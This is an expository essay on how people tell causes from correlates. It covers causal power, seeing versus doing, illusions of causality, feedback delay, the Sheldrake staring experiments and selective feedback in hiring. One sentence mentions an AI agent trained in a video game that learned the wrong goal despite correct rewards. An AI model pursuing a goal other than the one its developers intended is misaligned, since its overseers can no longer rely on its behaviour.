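At least two explanations fit this record. The falling needle might cause storms, with an 80% chance each time. Or low pressure might arrive on 20 days, move the needle every time and bring a storm 80% of the time. Both would produce the same 100-day record, so no rule that uses only this record can distinguish them. Watching for 10,000 days would give her a more precise ΔP but wouldn't help her choose between the two explanations.

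The two explanations differ in what would happen if she pushed the needle down herself every day. Under the first, storms would become much more common, while under the second there would still be about 24 in 100 days. Pushing the needle down is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a storm when the needle is observed to be low as P(storm | low), which is 0.8 here, and the probability when someone sets it low as P(storm | do(low)), which is 0.24 if pressure is the cause.

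More cues would help only if they sometimes disagreed. If she also had a pressure gauge, and her barometer sometimes stuck, she would see storms follow low gauge readings while the barometer's needle stayed up, and the associative strength would move from the barometer to the gauge. If the two instruments always agreed, they would share that strength.

Even with every relevant cue in view, the rule can mistake a real cause for a useless one when causes form a chain, as Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) point out in *Seeing Versus Doing*. Suppose a medicine lowers a child's fever, and the lower temperature lets the child sleep. Among children whose fever has fallen, those who took the medicine sleep no better than those who did not. A learner who holds temperature constant will therefore assign the medicine no strength, even though it would help a feverish child sleep. Holding wine constant was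 right in the cheese example because wine was a confounder, but temperature is how the medicine works, so holding it constant hides the medicine's effect. The learner cannot tell from strengths alone whether a cue is a confounder or a link in the causal chain.

People often do better than the rule because they know more than the record contains. Cheng's example is a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Nobody concludes that the crowing raises the sun, which she suggests is because people have learned from other experience that sounds don't lift things. She also notes that someone can be equally sure that dinner goes with sunset and that dinner doesn't cause it. A rule that stores a single strength for each cue can't represent both beliefs.

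### Causal power

Cheng proposed that people treat contingency as evidence about something they can't observe, the power of a cause to produce its effect. She defines it as the probability that the cause, when present, produces the outcome. In the example, the woman gets a headache on 20% of evenings without wine. Wine can show what it does only on the other 80%, because she can't get a headache that she already has. If wine has power *p*, headaches should occur on 0.2 + 0.8*p* of the evenings with wine. The record shows 0.6, so *p* is 0.5. In general,

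causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(outcome | no cue))

The formula assumes that only the candidate cause and its alternatives, known or unknown, influence the outcome. It also assumes that these causes produce the outcome independently of each other, that their powers do not depend on how often they occur, and that the alternatives are just as common when the candidate is present as when it is absent. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, shows that Cheng's account tacitly uses a "noisy-OR" network, in which each cause has a separate chance of producing the outcome.

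Under the formula, a ΔP of zero can mean either that a candidate cause has no effect or that its effect can't be determined. Cheng once went to a doctor who scratched a grid on her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives came up everywhere, because she was also allergic to scratches. Every food had a ΔP of zero, but nobody could conclude that the foods were harmless. The formula gives no value in this case, because it divides by zero when the outcome always occurs even without the candidate cause.

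For a cause that prevents an outcome, the divisor is P(outcome | no cue), so the problem arises when the outcome never occurs without the cue. For example, testing a pill on people without headaches cannot establish whether it relieves headaches. Cheng cites experiments in which people took account of the ceiling. When the outcome always occurred, with or without the candidate cause, participants who had the option of saying they were uncertain did so, and the others gave ratings about midway between causal and not causal.

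Causal power does not solve the barometer problem. The formula would give the barometer a power of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, because low pressure is far more common when the needle is down, which violates the last assumption. Cheng writes that if breast-feeding mothers are more absent-minded than others, a person who knows that they also lose more sleep should not attribute the absent-mindedness to breast-feeding. But her theory predicts that people will guard only against alternatives they know about. The best way to make the assumption true is to manipulate the candidate cause, because the learner then sets the needle regardless of the pressure.

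Whether people judge causes this way is less certain. *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003) says that most researchers in the area accept causal power as the correct standard, but that Klaus Lober and David Shanks, among others, questioned whether it describes human judgment. Cheng claims only that people follow a rough, qualitative version of it.

### Seeing and doing

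Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether people who have only observed something can work out what would happen if somebody intervened. One defence of associative learning is that people learn from watching barometers that the readings predict the weather, and learn separately, from adjusting barometers, that changing the reading doesn't change the weather. On that view, someone who has never adjusted a barometer should not know that doing so has no effect on the weather.

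In their second experiment, 48 students at the University of Göttingen read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half read that scientists suspected pixin of causing both sonin and xanthan, which makes pixin a common cause, like air pressure. The other half read that scientists suspected a chain, in which sonin causes pixin and pixin causes xanthan. Both groups then studied the same 20 animals. Sixteen had either high levels of all three substances or normal levels of all three, and the other four were mixed.

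The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In one question a doctor had raised the animals' sonin, and in the other their sonin was naturally high. If pixin is the common cause, raising sonin does not affect xanthan, so about 10 of the 20 animals should have high xanthan, the same as in the original group. Naturally high sonin is a sign of high pixin, so the answer to the second question is 16. In the chain, the answer to both questions is 16.

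| Causal story | Someone raises sonin | Sonin happens to be high |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 9.0 (correct: 10) | 14.8 (correct: 16) |
| Chain | 14.0 (correct: 16) | 13.7 (correct: 16) |

On average, the students gave different answers to the two questions only when they should have. An earlier experiment with 50 students and five substances had a similar result. The students were worse at imagining that somebody lowered sonin. In the common-cause group, their average estimate was 6.3 when the correct answer was again 10.

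The 9.0 could also reflect confusion, because a confused person might guess 10, the middle of a scale from 0 to 20. The third experiment helps address this by using problems whose correct answers are not 10. Thirty-two students read about a bacterium that gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies, and the bacterium was either common (16 of 20 dogs) or rare (4 of 20). They estimated how many of 20 new dogs would have antibodies if all of them received a substance that causes stomach trouble. The correct answers were 15 for the common bacterium and 5 for the rare one, and the students averaged 13.3 and 8.3. For a substance that cures stomach trouble, the correct answers were the same, but the students averaged 9.0 and 5.9. Their estimates were correctly higher for the common bacterium, but the difference was at most half what it should have been. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some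 students answered the intervention questions as if they were about observation.

The experiments show that people can reason from a causal diagram to the result of an action they have never seen, which a learner with only associations can't do. But the experimenters supplied the diagram, and the students had all the cases on paper and unlimited time. Someone who has picked up a pattern without noticing it has no diagram to reason from. Waldmann and Hagmayer mention other studies in which people had to find the causal structure from the data alone. They had some success by watching and did somewhat better, though still far from perfectly, when they could intervene.

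Young children seem ready to treat a correlate as a cause. In Choi and Rakison's *First Contact* (2025), 51 children aged three to six saw, for example, a red square with a purple diamond inside. They then saw a plain red square move towards a machine, which lit up. Asked which of two new toys would set the machine off, most chose the one with the purple diamond, although they had only seen the diamond inside the square. In half of the tasks the square touched the object it seemed to set off, and in the other half it stopped short. After adjusting for what the children remembered, their choices followed the correlation about 71% of the time in both cases, but older children learned better when the objects touched and younger ones when they didn't. A machine can respond to something at a distance, so the children who ignored the gap were not necessarily wrong.

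### Belief in useless treatments

A barometer predicts storms without causing them, but people also come to believe in causes that have no relation to the outcome. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) compares these beliefs to optical illusions because anyone can experience them under the right conditions.

*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (2019) describes the usual experiment. Participants see a series of patients with an invented disease and learn whether each patient took a drug and whether that patient recovered. At the end they rate how effective the drug is, usually from 0 to 100. The experimenter has arranged for patients to recover equally often with and without the drug, so ΔP and the correct rating are both zero. People are generally good at recognising real contingencies, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides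 (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024), but they tend to give a positive rating to supposed causes that have no effect.

People overestimate the influence of a supposed cause most when the outcome is common. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (2024) describes an early experiment in which participants had 40 trials to press a button or not and see whether a light came on. They judged the button to have more influence when the light came on often, even if pressing made no difference. Later experimenters have found this outcome-density effect in quite different conditions. *Causal illusions in the classroom* (2020) cites one study that gave people a single trial a day for 24 days, and others in which the supposed cause made the outcome less likely.

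The illusion is also stronger when the supposed cause occurs often, especially if the outcome is common too, as *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (2013) explains. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients take a useless drug and that 80% of patients recover whether or not they take it. Then 64 patients take the drug and get better. If only 20 patients take it and 20% recover, that number falls to 4. ΔP is zero in both cases, but the first has 16 times as many apparent successes.

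Many people take remedies for colds and back pain under roughly the first set of conditions. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world*, argue that the effect can explain why ineffective therapies are popular for illnesses that often clear up by themselves.

Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013), in *Illusion of Control*, propose that people believe they control chance events because they act often, whereas psychologists have usually attributed the belief to a wish to protect self-esteem. Someone trying to get a result acts at nearly every opportunity, and so sees many results follow an action. Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, extend this explanation to expectations. A person who expects a treatment to work uses it more, and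 the resulting coincidences seem to prove her right.

A learner who follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule would have the illusion only for a while. At first the learner credits recoveries to both the drug and the general situation. Patients who recover without the drug then strengthen the link between the situation and recovery, and the drug's link to recovery slowly returns to zero. More experience should therefore remove the illusion, but the title of the 2019 paper indicates that it can survive extensive training. If so, the rule is at best an incomplete description of how people judge causes.

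Part of the illusory causation effect comes from measuring it on scales that run in only one direction (*Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, 2023). On a scale from 0 to 100, people who are merely unsure whether a useless drug works can only err upwards, so their average rating would still be above zero. This is less of a problem for comparisons between common and rare outcomes, since both groups use the same scale.

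Giving a higher rating when the outcome is common isn't always a mistake either. By Cheng's formula, a ΔP of 0.2 means a causal power of 0.2 if the outcome never occurs without the cause, and 0.67 if it occurs 70% of the time without it. But when ΔP is zero, causal power is zero at every base rate below 100%, so the formula doesn't justify believing that a useless drug works.

These experiments give participants complete and accurate information, which makes them kind learning environments by the 2015 definition. The mistake comes from how people weigh that information. Outside the laboratory, a person who always takes the remedy also never sees what happens when she doesn't take it, so she would lack the evidence to correct her mistake even if she weighed everything properly.

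### When a correlate is good enough

A correlate is enough for many purposes. In the example above, a sailor who stays in harbour when the barometer is low is right about storms 80% of the time, and knowing about air pressure wouldn't improve that figure. Doctors rely on correlates whenever they infer a disease from its symptoms. As Waldmann and Hagmayer note, people can reason back from an effect to its cause, but they can't produce the cause by manipulating the effect.

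A correlate predicts an outcome well as long as the link between them stays the same. A barometer predicts storms because both are tied to air pressure, and it works as long as weather is the main thing that changes the pressure. If a sailor who learned to use it in the harbour carries it up a mountain, it will read low even in sunshine, because pressure also falls with height. The barometer still measures pressure correctly, but the environment has become wicked because the mountain, his target setting, differs from the harbour, his learning setting.

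A cue that is only correlated with an outcome can also stop predicting it when someone changes the cue directly. Pushing up a barometer's needle won't stop a storm, and bringing down a fever won't remove the infection behind it. Someone other than the learner may make the change. Hogarth's personnel manager may have a test that predicts performance well because able people happen to score highly. If candidates find out what is on the test and practise for it, their scores will rise without their work improving, and the manager's records will no longer help her judge the people she is hiring.

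Knowing the cause protects a learner better than knowing a correlate, but not completely. A dropped cigarette causes forest fires only where there is oxygen, and Cheng points out that people leave oxygen out of the explanation because every forest has it. Someone who had learned about cigarettes only in forests would wrongly expect a fire in a laboratory that excludes oxygen. In another forest, she would still know to keep people from dropping cigarettes, whereas a learner who had noticed only that fires follow picnics might try banning food, which would not prevent the fires.

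## Does prompt, clear feedback lead learners to causes?

Someone who learns by association can tell a cause from a correlate only if she sees cases where one occurs without the other. John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. He argues that implicit learning is more likely to pick up causal patterns when information is clear, feedback quickly follows what the learner does, and errors matter. If he is right, people can improve their intuitions by choosing where to practise, without knowing in advance which patterns are causal.

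### Vervaeke's argument

Vervaeke makes the claim in *Flow, Metaphor, and the Axial Revolution*, the second lecture of his video series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, and Lesser quotes his argument at length in *20 • Flow and intuition*. The argument starts from Hogarth's *Educating Intuition*. When implicit learning goes well, people call the result intuition, and when it goes badly, they call it bias or prejudice, but Vervaeke says the process is the same. In his view, a bigot has picked up correlational patterns and mistaken them for causal ones.

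One of Vervaeke's examples is that couples who have bigger weddings tend to stay married longer. They also tend to have more friends and more money, which help a marriage last, while the wedding itself does not. Vervaeke thinks that telling people to look for causes deliberately won't solve the problem, since implicit learning works so well because it is implicit. But people can control the environment in which they learn.

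Vervaeke's model for a good environment is science, which he describes as a way of telling causal patterns from correlational ones. Scientists measure things clearly, check whether a change in one variable closely follows a change in another, and test hypotheses that can fail. He credits Hogarth with the idea of giving implicit learning the same three advantages. Vervaeke adds that these are also conditions for flow, an idea he developed with Leo Ferraro and Arianne Herrera-Bennett in the 2018 chapter *Flow as Spontaneous Thought*.

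Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task, which tends to happen when the task is slightly beyond a person's skill. Vervaeke's favourite example is a rock climber, who can see the rock in front of her, feels at once whether a hold works, and may fall if she is wrong. He concludes that her implicit learning has a much better chance of finding causal patterns.

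Little direct evidence supports any of this. Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Flow and intuition*, mention anecdotal reports that people's intuitions are clearer and more accurate during flow, but write that the idea "has neither been formally tested nor empirically explained". Vervaeke's claim about causes is narrower and would need its own test.

The comparison with science also leaves out intervention, the most important part. In Vervaeke's example of an experiment, the experimenter changes a patient's drug dosage to see whether the symptoms improve. None of the three conditions requires such an intervention. Suppose a doctor instead lets patients decide how much of a painkiller to take, records the exact doses, and asks an hour later how much pain they are in. Her information is clear, the feedback is prompt, and mistakes matter to everyone involved. But patients in the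 worst pain will take the most, so high doses may go with more pain even if the drug works well.

The wedding example has the same problem. Even if couples could find out on their wedding night how long their marriage would last, bigger weddings would still be correlated with longer marriages, and the feedback would not show why.

### A disagreement about berries

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, one reader questioned this argument in a thread about the lectures, *[Lecture Club] Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. Correlations seemed useful enough to this reader, since a person who knows that purple berries are poisonous more often than red ones can avoid the purple ones without knowing why. The reader also didn't see why clear information, quick feedback and errors that have consequences should lead people to causes in particular, and complained that Vervaeke hadn't elaborated.

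Another reader answered by considering the opposite of each condition. If information is unclear, a learner misses the similarities and differences she needs to find a cause. If berries come in two similar shades, for example, she will record some in the wrong group. If feedback is slow, she can't easily check a suspicion. When illness comes 8 to 48 hours after she eats a berry, anything she ate in the meantime could be responsible, and testing a dozen foods would take a dozen long experiments. If errors don't matter, she will ignore them and learn nothing. The reader didn't know why Vervaeke had chosen these three conditions, but guessed that they came from research on flow.

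This explains well why the conditions help people learn, but it doesn't show that they help people learn causes more than correlates. Someone who confuses two shades of berry will also fail to notice a mere correlation between colour and illness. And if errors don't matter to her, she has no more reason to learn correlates than causes.

The reply comes closest to defending Vervaeke in its point about checking. A person who suspects a berry can eat one by itself, and if the result comes quickly, she can repeat the test often. But she still has to do the experiment. Suppose she always eats the berries wrapped in the same leaves and falls ill within a minute every time. The feedback is clear and fast, but she can't tell whether the berries or the leaves are to blame. She would find out by eating one without the other, even if she then had to wait two days for the result.

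How she varies her meals can matter more than how long she waits for feedback. Suppose that exactly one of the dozen foods is harmful and always makes her ill within two days. Testing them one at a time could take 24 days. If she instead eats half of them together, then half of whichever group must contain the harmful one, and so on, she needs at most four meals and eight days, even though she still waits two days after each meal.

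Higher stakes don't always help either, since the people in the experiments by Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues did best under moderate penalties.

### A few seconds' delay

Promptness is the easiest of Vervaeke's conditions to test, because an experimenter can delay an outcome without making it any less likely. Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson did so in *Temporal Contiguity and the Judgement of Causality by Human Subjects* (1989). Participants pressed a key and judged how far this caused a triangle to light up. Each press had a 75% chance of lighting the triangle, which never lit up otherwise. The researchers varied the delay between press and light from 0 to 16 seconds. The longer the delay, the less people thought the key was responsible, and beyond about two seconds they could no longer tell a working key from one that did nothing.

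Even a short delay can hide a strong effect, because people have to decide which events belong together to work out a contingency, and a delay makes this harder. Suppose a woman presses a key every ten seconds for 100 seconds, and each press turns on a light exactly four seconds later. If she divides the time into two-second intervals, none of the ten intervals that start with a press contains a light, but ten of the other 40 do. ΔP is then 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the key appears to keep the light off. If she uses five-second intervals, all ten that start with a press contain a light and none of the other ten do, so ΔP is 1.

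How long an effect should take depends on how its cause works, and people often know something about that. They expect a pot of water to take several minutes to boil, for example, so the delay doesn't make them doubt that the stove heats it. In *Knowledge Mediates the Timeframe of Covariation Assessment in Human Causal Induction* (2002) and a follow-up the next year, Marc Buehner and Jon May found that delays harmed causal learning much less when people were aware that the cause might take time to work. In *Abolishing the Effect of Reinforcement Delay on Human Causal Learning* (2004), they eliminated the harm entirely with a subtle change to the instructions. People can therefore learn about causes without prompt feedback if they know how long to wait.

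These experiments support part of Vervaeke's claim, since people who don't expect a delay are better at noticing a cause when its effect follows quickly. But Shanks and colleagues' participants had only one possible cause to judge, so the experiment couldn't show whether prompt feedback helps people tell a cause from a correlate. Testing that would require a second possible cause, such as a lamp that flashed with most presses of the key. Prompt feedback also doesn't prevent false beliefs. In the button experiments on illusions of causality, people saw immediately whether the light came on and still overestimated how much a useless button controlled it.

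Judging a key is also a fairly deliberate task, whereas Vervaeke is concerned with implicit learning. *Delayed Feedback Effects on Rule-Based and Information-Integration Category Learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) describes a task closer to implicit learning. Participants learned by trial and error to sort striped patches that varied in stripe width and tilt. In the rule-based version, they could succeed with a rule that is easy to state, such as putting all the wide stripes in one category. In the information-integration version, they had to combine width and tilt in a way that is hard to put into words.

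Delaying the feedback by up to ten seconds made no difference to people learning the simple rule, but it made the others less accurate, apparently because more of them fell back on simple rules that didn't fit. Maddox and colleagues took this as evidence for two learning systems, an implicit one that depends on a chemical signal in the brain arriving soon after the response, and an explicit one that can keep a rule in mind until the feedback comes.

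Dunn, Newell and Kalish challenged this conclusion in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (2012). These experiments show another pattern on the screen during the delay. They found that the delay harmed one kind of learning more than the other with some patterns but not others. The pattern may therefore have interfered with people's memory of the patch, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how implicit learning depends on timing. They also argued that such a difference isn't enough to show that people have two separate learning systems.

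The dispute matters for theories of the brain, but neither side's answer would give Vervaeke much support. The experimenters chose where to draw the line between the categories, so wide stripes don't cause a patch to belong to one. If prompt feedback improves implicit learning here, it helps people learn an arbitrary pattern.

### Illness hours after a meal

Animals can also learn from feedback that arrives very late. In the 1960s the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found that rats avoid the taste of a drink if they become ill after drinking it, even when the illness begins an hour or more later. Later experimenters extended the gap to many hours. These results were hard to reconcile with the usual view that a delay of even a few seconds could prevent animals from learning an association.

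Garcia and Robert Koelling helped explain it in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. The researchers made some of the rats ill and gave others an electric shock. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse. The rats were therefore prepared to connect illness with taste and pain with what they saw and heard, rather than treating all cues as equally likely causes.

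An expectation like this can replace prompt feedback because it narrows the search for a cause. A rat that falls ill in the evening has seen, heard and smelled thousands of things since the morning, but it has probably eaten only a few. The expectation is usually good, since bad food causes a lot of illness. It also differs from the knowledge in Buehner and May's experiments because no one has to tell the rat about food poisoning.

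But this expectation only favours a type of cue, and a cue of that type may merely correlate with the cause. Garcia's rats learned to avoid the flavoured water, although it was harmless and the researchers had made them ill by other means. Ilene Bernstein reported in *Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy* (1978) that children who ate an unusual ice cream before a treatment that upsets the stomach were later less likely to choose that ice cream, even though the treatment had caused their nausea. Even if the nausea had started sooner, the ice cream would still have come before it every time.

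### Guessing when someone is staring

Vervaeke says that much of what looks like psychic ability is people implicitly picking up on complex patterns. An experiment on staring is an unusually clear example of how prompt feedback can help people exploit a pattern unrelated to the cause they have in mind.

The biologist Rupert Sheldrake argues that people can sense when someone is staring at them from behind. In his tests, one person sits with her back to another, who stares at her or looks away on each trial, following a list that is meant to be random, and she guesses which. *The ability to detect unseen staring* (Colwell, Schröder and Sladen, 2000) reports a test that used Sheldrake's own lists. Twelve volunteers who believed in the effect sat with their backs to a one-way mirror, and each did 240 trials in 12 sequences of 20. They got no feedback for the first 60 trials. After that, the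 word "correct" or "false" appeared on a screen after every guess. *The psychic staring effect* (Marks and Colwell, 2000) describes the procedure in more detail.

Random guessing should give 15 correct answers out of 30 on each type of trial, or 30 out of 60 in total. The volunteers' average scores were as follows.

| Trials | Feedback | Correct when someone stared (of 30) | Correct when nobody stared (of 30) | Total (of 60) |
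|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | No | 16.42 | 13.50 | 29.92 |
| 61–120 | Yes | 17.25 | 13.67 | 30.92 |
| 121–180 | Yes | 17.75 | 15.33 | 33.08 |
| 181–240 | Yes | 18.67 | 16.00 | 34.67 |

People did no better than chance without feedback, but with it they got an average of 98.7 out of 180 right (guessing should have given 90) and improved from block to block. Someone who believed in a sixth sense could easily conclude that the feedback was training it.

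But the lists weren't random. In a sequence of 20 trials, there are 19 chances for a trial to repeat the one before it, so a random list should contain about 9.5 repetitions. Sheldrake's 12 lists averaged 7.42, so staring and not staring alternated 61% of the time. The lists also had far too few runs of three identical trials.

A person can exploit this without sensing anything. If trials alternate 60% of the time, someone who always guesses the opposite of the last correct answer will be right 60% of the time. If she does this only sometimes, her score will be lower. Suppose she guesses the opposite on a share *q* of trials and repeats the last answer on the rest. She is then right on

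0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

of trials. That gives 50% if she guesses the opposite half of the time, 56% if she does so on 80% of trials, and 60% if she always does. The volunteers reached 57.8% in the last block, so this simple habit could account for their success. It also explains why they needed feedback, because no one can guess the opposite of the last answer without knowing what the last answer was.

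Colwell and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 12 participants and properly random sequences. The participants again got feedback, but they scored no better than chance and, according to Marks and Colwell, didn't improve with practice. We would expect this if people in the first experiment had relied on the lists. If they had been learning to sense a stare, random lists should have made no difference.

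The second experiment tested only 12 people, but each made many guesses. Marks and Colwell report that it had ten sequences and that the first sequence was practice, which leaves 2,160 guesses in total. (Colwell and colleagues' summary gives 12 sequences.) Sheldrake reports that people are typically right about 55% of the time, which would mean 1,188 correct answers instead of the 1,080 expected by chance. If the guesses are independent, chance alone would usually give a total within about 23 of 1,080. An ability of the size Sheldrake describes should therefore have been visible, though a much weaker one might not have been.

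### Sheldrake's reply

Sheldrake rejects this explanation. In Psi Encyclopedia's *Sense of Being Stared At*, he argues that people who had learned a hidden pattern should have improved on both types of trial, but participants' scores rose only when someone was looking. Sheldrake (2001) had already made the general argument that above-chance scores on looking trials alone count against implicit learning, cheating and recording errors. Colwell and colleagues also noticed that scores were above chance only on staring trials. They thought this was inconsistent with another ordinary explanation, that the lists happened to match people's existing ideas of randomness, so they preferred implicit learning.

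The averages in the table suggest a simpler answer. In the first block, before anyone had feedback, participants said that someone was staring in about 33 of 60 trials (16.42 correctly and 16.50 incorrectly), although someone was staring in only 30. This habit raises the score on staring trials and lowers it on the others. Participants still said "staring" about 33 times in the last block. Meanwhile, their correct answers rose about equally on both kinds of trial, by 2.25 on staring trials and 2.50 on the others. But on the non-staring trials they started well below the 15 expected by chance and ended only slightly above it.

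Sheldrake considers whether a bias towards answering "looking" explains the pattern in his own experiments. He finds this implausible because people would then also have to be good at detecting when nobody is looking. But people who are exploiting patterns in a list can do this easily, since the last answer predicts that nobody will stare just as well as it predicts that somebody will.

He makes a stronger point about the second experiment, which used a different starer as well as different lists. Some researchers believe results in this field depend on who does the staring. Scientific American's *Rupert's Resonance* describes a joint study in which Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in psychic phenomena, got positive results while the sceptic Richard Wiseman got chance results. Sheldrake suggested that Wiseman's negative expectations might have affected how he looked at people. The column replies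 that a theory can't be tested if both success and failure count in its favour. Colwell's experiment would still have been better controlled if the same person had done the staring both times.

Sheldrake also cites positive results that the lists can't explain. They come from more than 5,000 trials in which people tossed coins to decide when to stare, other trials without feedback, and a computerised test at a science museum in Amsterdam with more than 18,700 pairs of visitors. If these results are sound, pattern learning can't fully explain his findings. However, he admits that the museum test was unsupervised and that some people may have cheated. Marks and Colwell object that his research did little to control for sensory cues, such as sounds that give the starer away. Feedback could help people learn those cues too, even if the lists were random.

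Marks and Colwell also did not show that their participants were following the pattern. They could have checked whether people guessed the opposite of the last answer, and whether they did so more often as the experiment went on. Sheldrake says he offered to examine the data and they declined. Marks repeats the explanation in a later article, *Ability to detect unseen staring* (2003), and says that even a mouse could notice such patterns, but he gives no trial-by-trial evidence.

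This leaves some doubt about whether the participants learned anything. Marks notes that people tend to expect random events to alternate more often than they do, so the participants may have arrived with a habit of guessing the opposite of the last answer. Feedback would then have let them use that habit without teaching them anything new. Colwell and colleagues set aside a similar explanation because of the staring-only result, but that reason is weak if the result comes from a general tendency to say "staring".

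The improvement between blocks suggests learning, but the lists may have contributed to it. If Marks and Colwell give the number of repetitions in the order in which people saw the lists, always guessing the opposite would have scored about 34.5, 32.5 and 37.5 out of 60 in the three blocks with feedback. The last block would then have been the easiest to exploit, which could explain some of the final improvement.

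Lists that repeated more often than chance would help to settle this. If staring and not staring alternated only 39% of the time, people with a fixed habit of guessing the opposite of the last answer would score below chance. People who learned from the feedback would start to repeat the last answer and score above chance, and anyone who could truly feel a stare would do equally well with any list.

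Whether they learned the pattern or already expected it, the participants had almost everything Vervaeke asks for. They got clear feedback immediately after every guess, and as believers they presumably wanted to be right. The pattern that helped them was not causal, because a stare on one trial didn't cause the next trial to be different. Both trials came from the same list. In the second experiment the pattern was gone, and equally prompt feedback didn't help.

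### What the three conditions contribute

The Rescorla–Wagner rule illustrates how better feedback can speed up learning without helping a learner tell a cause from a correlate. Suppose the two always appear together with the outcome, and αβ, the speed of learning, is 0.05 for both. After ten cases, each has an associative strength of about 0.33. If clearer and more prompt feedback raises the speed to 0.2, each reaches about 0.50 in the same number of cases. The learner predicts the outcome much better, but still gives the cause and the correlate equal credit.

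The three conditions therefore speed up the learning of whatever predicts the feedback. This is often what people want, and it is enough when only the real cause predicts the feedback. But if a correlate predicts it equally well, a learner can tell which one is the cause only if the two vary separately or she already knows something that distinguishes them. Video games, which Vervaeke calls flow induction machines, give clear and prompt feedback, yet an AI agent that researchers trained in one learned the wrong goal from correct rewards.

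Vervaeke's account includes a source of variation outside his three conditions. He describes flow as a series of insights in which a climber or jazz musician keeps abandoning one pattern and trying another, which he says gives implicit learning new patterns to pick up. Someone who tries many different moves is intervening in small ways, so she has a better chance of separating what causes success from what merely accompanies it. This seems a better reason than prompt feedback to expect climbers to learn causes. It also suggests that the benefit comes from exploring, which people can do without being in flow.

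Even with prompt, clear feedback, a climber can separate the effects of two features only if they vary independently where she practises. Suppose all the large holds in her gym are red and all the small ones are blue. She will soon reach for red without thinking, and each secure grip will immediately reinforce the habit. She could find out that colour doesn't matter if somebody painted a few of the small holds red.

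## How do a learner's own decisions distort the feedback?

A learner's own decisions often make her experience misleading. When she chooses whom to hire or what to try again, she also chooses which outcomes she will see, and how she treats the people or things she chose can change how they turn out.

### The applicants nobody hired

Selective feedback arrives only for some cases, usually those the learner chose. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) gave the example of hiring, where an employer never sees how the people she rejected would have done. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that this makes it hard for her to judge whether a sign of promise, such as an Ivy League degree, predicts success.

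In a hypothetical example, an employer has 100 applicants for 50 jobs. She gives them a test that has nothing to do with the work and hires the 50 who pass. Seventy percent of the applicants would do well in the job, and because the test is useless, that share is the same among those who pass and those who fail.

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and she hired them | 35 | 15 |
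| Failed, and she rejected them | 35 | 15 |

The employer sees only the first row. Thirty-five of her 50 hires do well, so the test seems sound. But she made the right decision about only 50 of the 100 applicants (35 good hires and 15 good rejections), which is no better than tossing a coin. Of her 50 mistakes, she can see only the 15 bad hires, because the 35 good applicants she rejected now work for someone else. The contingency between passing and doing well is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, but she has no way to find the second number, the success rate among the applicants she rejected.

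How good the test looks therefore depends mostly on how easy the job is. Suppose that only 30 of 100 applicants could do a harder job, and that a useful test passes 50 applicants, including 22 of those 30. The employer sees 22 of 50 hires succeed, or 44%, and may well drop the test. But only 8 of the 50 applicants who failed it could have done the job, so those who passed were nearly three times as likely to be able to do it.

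Selection can also create a pattern that doesn't exist among the applicants. Suppose that half of another 100 applicants are good at maths and half are charming, and the two qualities are unrelated, so 25 people have both and 25 have neither. The employer hires everyone who has at least one. Of her 50 employees who are good at maths, 25 are charming. Her other 25 employees are all charming, because she hired them for their charm. She may conclude that people who are good at maths tend to be less charming, and hiring more people by the same rule would make her more certain. Psychologists use the term "illusory correlation" for a relation that people see but that doesn't exist, and Hogarth and colleagues give filtered experience as one of its causes.

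### Treating people differently

The employer with the useless test now gives each of her 50 hires an excellent mentor, and 45 of them do well instead of 35, so the test looks even more accurate. This is a treatment effect, in which something the learner does after making a judgment changes the outcome she uses to check that judgment.

Selective feedback and treatment effects need different fixes. Suppose the employer tracks down the 50 people she rejected and learns that 35 of them are doing well in similar jobs elsewhere, without mentors. If the people she hired had not been mentored either, she could conclude that the test is useless. But they were, so she compares their 90% success rate with 70% and concludes that passing the test raises a person's chances by 20 percentage points. Her conclusion is false even though she now has an outcome for every applicant. She would have to mentor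 both groups or neither to find out whether the test works.

The best-known example comes from Hillel Einhorn's 1980 paper *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making*. A waiter who is too busy to serve everyone well gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well. Good service brings good tips, and he takes them as proof that he can judge customers.

Suppose (again in invented numbers) that he serves 20 well-dressed customers and 20 scruffy ones in an evening, and that clothes have nothing to do with tipping. Any customer will leave a good tip 80% of the time after good service and 40% after poor service. He gives the well-dressed customers good service and the scruffy ones poor service, and gets 16 good tips from the first group but only 8 from the second. Unlike the employer, he sees every outcome within the hour. He could discover his mistake by giving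 good service to some of the scruffy customers instead of some of the well-dressed ones. This wouldn't reduce his tips on average, but he thinks it would, so he has little reason to try.

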